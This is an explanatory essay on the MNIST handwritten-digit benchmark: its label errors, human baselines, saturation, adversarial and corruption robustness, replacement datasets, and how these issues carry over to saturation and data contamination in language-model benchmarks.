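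They wrote that the ideal check would be a second test set, split at random from the same collection and hidden for several years, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The lost MNIST digits come close to that by accident. The much smaller drop on MNIST fits their view that differences between old and new images matter more than reuse of the test set, although digits are also an easier task.

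*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants could score their entries repeatedly on one set of data, which determined a public ranking. A separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes from such results that rankings, not scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but was designed to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

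This is reassuring for a field in which, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm largely depends on beating the best existing result. But Hardt does not extend the claim to current language-model benchmarks. These models have learned from different data, and the benchmarks combine scores on many tasks into one ranking, so adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Stable rankings also help little when the leading entries are two images apart, because their order was not reliable in the first place.

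### Wrong answers in the answer key

At error rates this low, the labels become a problem. Keysers pointed to a test image labelled 9 that a good classifier should arguably read as a 4. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019), Müller and Markert trained a network on each of several datasets and reviewed the examples whose recorded labels the network rated least likely. They showed four mislabelled MNIST digits, all from the training set, so these do not directly affect the count of test errors.

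Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test images for wrong labels. They had a small convolutional network predict the label of each image without having trained on it, and flagged the 100 images whose recorded labels looked most doubtful. Five online workers then judged each flagged image, choosing the recorded label, the network's alternative, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

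By this standard, 15 labels were wrong, or 0.15% of the test set. That was the lowest share among the ten datasets in the study, which averaged at least 3.3%. For ten of the 15 images, most workers chose the network's alternative label. For three, most chose neither label, and the other two had no majority. The workers could be mistaken, and nobody checked the 9,900 images that the network had not flagged, so the true number of wrong labels could be lower or higher.

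If all 15 labels are wrong, a classifier with nine counted errors must have matched at least six of them. Even if only the ten labels with an agreed correction are wrong, it must have matched at least one, and a perfect reader would have an error rate of 0.10%, slightly worse than the 0.09% record. A classifier can match a wrong label by luck or because the training set contains similar mistakes. The selection method favored lucky matches, because An and colleagues kept the networks that matched the recorded labels most often.

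Label errors do not always change the ranking of models when the differences between them are large. Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of ImageNet images, about 6% of which were wrong, and found that the order of 34 models stayed largely the same. But when they ranked the models only on the images with corrected labels, the model that came first under the old labels came 29th under the new ones, and the model that had come last came first. On MNIST, the records of 2012 and 2013 differed by two images, fewer than the 15 with doubtful labels. Müller and Markert recommended retesting the best classifiers on cleaned data when their error rates were below the estimated rate of wrong labels, and gave MNIST as an example.

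## What a near-perfect score leaves out

By 2013 the best MNIST classifiers misread about two digits in a thousand, and chance and wrong labels made it hard to tell which classifier was best. MNIST had reached saturation, meaning that good methods scored too close to the benchmark's ceiling for it to separate them. Validity is how well a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An MNIST score could be taken as a measure of skill at reading these particular writers' digits, at reading handwriting in general, or at learning from images of any kind. It is much better evidence of the first skill than of the other two.

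Classifiers can reach near-perfect scores on a valid test simply because they have mastered the task. A test that measures the wrong thing can still separate methods clearly, so ranking the methods can't show whether the test measures the right thing.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, express saturation as a number. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then calculate exp(−R²). The result is near 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and near 0 when it could not. They treat 0.7 or more as high saturation.

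The index is about 0.86 for five leading MNIST results from 2010 to 2020, with error rates of 0.35%, 0.31%, 0.23%, 0.21% and 0.09%. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the size of each test set with its square root, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so MNIST's 10,000 images count as only 100. If all 10,000 are counted, the index is almost zero, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 9 errors and 35. Whether MNIST is saturated therefore depends partly on whether one compares neighbouring records or records ten years apart.

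### How well people read the digits

In their 1995 comparison, LeCun and colleagues set their best error rate, 0.7%, beside "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%". They did not explain how they made the estimate.

NIST measured human error during the 1992 contest, when Jon Geist, who chaired the organising committee, read the first 10,000 student digits with an error rate of 1.57%. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) describes the procedure. The digits appeared on a screen one at a time, in random order, and Geist pressed either a number key or a question mark for each. He worked at about one digit a second, not two as the 1992 report had stated, sometimes for more than an hour at a time.

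Geist gave up on 1.22% of the digits and misread 0.35% of the rest. The 1.57% total counts every question mark as an error, so the 157 "errors" were about 122 refusals and 35 misreadings. After the contest, a technician read all of the student digits more slowly, then went back to the rejected ones with no time limit, and finished with an error rate of about 0.7%.

Students wrote half of the digits in the MNIST test set. If people read the cleaner census half perfectly, Geist's error rate would come to about 0.8% on MNIST and the technician's to about 0.35%. Counting only Geist's misreadings would give slightly under 0.2%, close to the Bell Labs estimate, though that may be a coincidence. LeNet 5 had matched a person by 1998 if the 0.8% figure is used, but even the 2013 record fell just short of the 0.2% estimate.

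None of these is a proper human baseline for MNIST. They come from two people who looked at NIST's original images, not MNIST's small grey versions. The labels used to score them were also slightly unfair. Wilkinson and colleagues had checked the labels on screens showing up to 1,024 examples of one digit, and they warned that an ambiguous 9 could pass as a 4 on a screen full of fours. A person who saw the same image alone might reasonably call it a 9 and be marked wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues also drew four shapes that together could represent all ten digits, and argued that an accuracy rate for separate characters is meaningless without human performance on the same characters.

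Even with a good baseline for single digits, we would learn little about how well machines read. Geist and colleagues considered recognizing isolated characters "essentially a solved problem", so in NIST's second contest machines had to read whole handwritten answers about people's jobs from census forms. The Census Bureau's typists had got 8.5% of these answers wrong. The best system submitted on time got 39.7% wrong, and it had to set aside more than 45% of the answers before its error rate on the rest fell to the typists' level.

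People use context when they read. Geist pointed out that a 4 on its own is much more likely to be mistaken for a 9 than a handwritten 49 is to be mistaken for 94, 44 or 99. The hardest step for the machines was probably separating the characters, which NIST had already done for the digits in MNIST. The report on this contest appeared in May 1994, just before MNIST was ready.

### Changes chosen to mislead

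A low error rate also did not guarantee that a classifier could handle small changes to the images. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used MNIST to test an explanation of why such inputs are easy to find.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier and its weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to push every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, which depends only on the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by

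ε·m·n

The limit on how much each pixel can change, ε, stays the same however many pixels an image has, but the effect on the weighted total grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if ε is a quarter of the range from white to black, the total can change by 196 times the average size of a weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks behave in a nearly linear way around any given image. If so, the same attack should work on them, with the signs taken from the gradient, which shows how the network's training error changes as each pixel changes:

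η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image x, and J is the training error. With ε at 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The same kind of network had an error rate of about 1% on the ordinary test. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

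Adding such images to the training data, which is called adversarial training, cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%. This supports the explanation, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while the effects of the attack's changes add up.

Adversarial training remains one of the most effective defences, but the standard version is slow because it makes a new altered copy of every training image at every step. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) altered only 20% to 30% of the images in each batch. They chose the images for which harmless changes such as cropping shifted the network's output most. They report that, on MNIST and three collections of photographs, their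 networks took less time to train than those from other adversarial training methods and resisted attacks about as well or better.

A network that survives one attack may still fail against a better one, so some researchers try to prove that no change within a given distance can alter its answer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that an exact proof can take impractically long, so most methods calculate a cautious bound instead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) tested a network that read 98.40% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly, and proved for about 95% that the correct answer would survive any change within a radius of 0.3. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested four networks on 300 images at a radius of 0.2 and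 proved the answers for 62% to 88% of them. Radii are comparable only if both studies measure distance in the same way, because a limit of 0.3 on the whole change allows far less than a limit of 0.3 on each pixel.

### Shifts, fog and bright light

Most image corruption happens without an attacker. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) altered the MNIST test images in 15 ways that might occur in practice, such as blur, fog, rotation and splashes. They made each change strong enough to hurt classifiers but, judging by eye, kept the digit readable. They tested an ordinary convolutional network and five networks designed to resist attacks. The table compares the ordinary network with one of the adversarially trained ones.

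| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.22% | 98.40% |
| Shot noise (fine grain) | 98.26% | 98.05% |
| Brightened | 97.32% | 44.64% |
| Impulse noise (stray specks) | 95.20% | 57.47% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% | 79.76% |
| Shifted | 56.33% | 53.75% |
| Average of all 16 sets | 91.21% | 80.06% |

The ordinary network's average error rate on the altered digits was about eleven times its rate on clean ones. (The published average accuracy includes the unaltered images; without them it is 90.68%.) More than half of the extra mistakes came from two changes, shifting the digit and reducing it to outlines. Shifts cause trouble because the Bell Labs group centred every digit in MNIST, so a network trained on it never has to learn that a 3 in the corner is still a 3. When Mu and Gilmer trained the network further on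 shifted digits, its accuracy on them rose to 99.07%.

Training on one kind of damage did not reliably help with others. Mu and Gilmer had started with 31 kinds. They trained the network on 30 and tested it on the one left out. Its average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

All five attack-resistant networks did worse than the ordinary one. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work that explains one of the failures. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so a network can cancel out small pixel changes by rounding every pixel to black or white. Rounding earns an excellent score for resisting attacks on MNIST, but it fails when the image is brightened enough to push background pixels over the threshold. The attack test separated methods very well, but it partly measured a trick that works only on two-tone images. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, where pixels take many values,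 adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on corrupted images.

Researchers still use corrupted MNIST digits, but not always the same ones. *RECAP* (2026) uses a test also called MNIST-C, but this version includes snow and frost, which Mu and Gilmer left out of their 15 corruptions. It also applies each corruption at five strengths, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Recent work on other scripts shows that a near-perfect score on clean characters may not predict accuracy on degraded ones. *Barnamala* (2026) compares two classifiers for Devanagari, the script of Hindi, that scored 99.75% and 99.71% on clean characters. On blurred characters, the first scored 97.0% and the second 37.6%, but on noisy ones the first scored 54.7% and the second 66.9%. *uTHCD-C* (2026) reports a network for Tamil characters that scored 95.8% when the strokes were thinned but 11.1% under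 impulse noise.

### What mixing the writers removed

Before retraining, the leading Devanagari classifier scored only 76.6% on characters from a different collection. A test on MNIST cannot show a drop like that, because the dataset's makers put both groups of writers into both the training set and the test set.

This was a good decision for comparing learning methods. Under NIST's split, a method could win because it happened to suit the students' handwriting. Others shared the Bell Labs group's objection. Geist and colleagues report an "overwhelming consensus" among the 1992 contestants that the next contest's training data should be more like its test data.

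But the split had also measured how well classifiers trained on census workers' digits could read the students' digits. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude was closer to the public's. A post office or bank installing a digit reader faces the same problem, since its customers' handwriting is not in the training set. MNIST's makers could have kept a second test set from unfamiliar kinds of writers, as some contestants had suggested. Researchers can still build one, because QMNIST records who wrote each digit.

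### Critics, defenders and replacements

By 2017 prominent researchers were asking their colleagues to stop relying on MNIST. Ian Goodfellow, who had used it for the adversarial experiments, complained on Twitter that the field was studying it more than ever instead of moving on to harder data. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that some bad ideas work on MNIST but not on real images, and that some good ideas do not help on MNIST, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. When Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf released a replacement, *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), they said MNIST was too easy, overused and unrepresentative of modern computer vision.

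Mu and Gilmer defended small datasets for early experiments, "when iteration speed is paramount". A new program that cannot learn MNIST probably has a bug, and finding that out takes minutes. MNIST also suits experiments on mechanisms, such as the work on subliminal learning, in which researchers need to run a network a hundred times and change one thing. Neither use requires MNIST to distinguish between the best methods. The rounding trick supports Chollet's view, however, because researchers who tested adversarial training only on MNIST and its corrupted version would have concluded that it makes networks more fragile.

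The replacements fix different faults. Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothing in ten classes but keeps MNIST's image size, file format and split, so old programs run on it unchanged. It is also harder. The 2026 study that proved answers for about 95% of MNIST images did so for only about 79% of Fashion-MNIST images, even at a slightly smaller radius. The network's ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 89.10%, which is below the record because networks built for such proofs are usually less accurate.

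EMNIST, which Cohen and colleagues released in 2017, adds letters from NIST's larger collection, but the characters are still separated and centred. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) reports accuracy of 94.8% to 95.6% on EMNIST letters under ten mild changes, including small rotations and shifts. Its new training method was never more than 0.14 percentage points better than the standard one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since a handwritten capital I and a lowercase l can look identical.

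MNIST-1D, which Sam Greydanus introduced in *Scaling Down Deep Learning* (2020), makes the data smaller and the task harder. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers instead of an image, and the patterns appear at varying positions. In the original tests, a linear classifier scored about 32%, a plain network 68% and a convolutional network 94%. All three kinds of method score above 90% on MNIST, so MNIST-1D shows much more clearly what convolution contributes, although it does not test whether a classifier can read.

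### Later benchmarks

Tests for language models now saturate much faster than MNIST did. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 of them and found high or very high saturation in 29. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the tests had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index gives the same gap in scores more weight when the test is larger.

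*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of expert questions from many subjects, designed to be very hard. When it was released in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise may come from letting the model use tools, but most of the room for improvement on the test was gone in under two years.

Another recent test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), resembles MNIST-C. It consists of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

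Unlike an MNIST classifier, a language model may have been trained on its test questions without anyone intending it. An MNIST classifier learns from 60,000 known images, which don't include the test images unless someone adds them. Otherwise, researchers could overfit the test only indirectly, by choosing methods that scored well on it. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and answers may also appear. A model can then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out, and outsiders may have no way to check.

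This happened with SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. MNIST also has wrong labels, but only about 15 in 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified as an example of scores that level off because of faults in the test, even though the models may still be improving.
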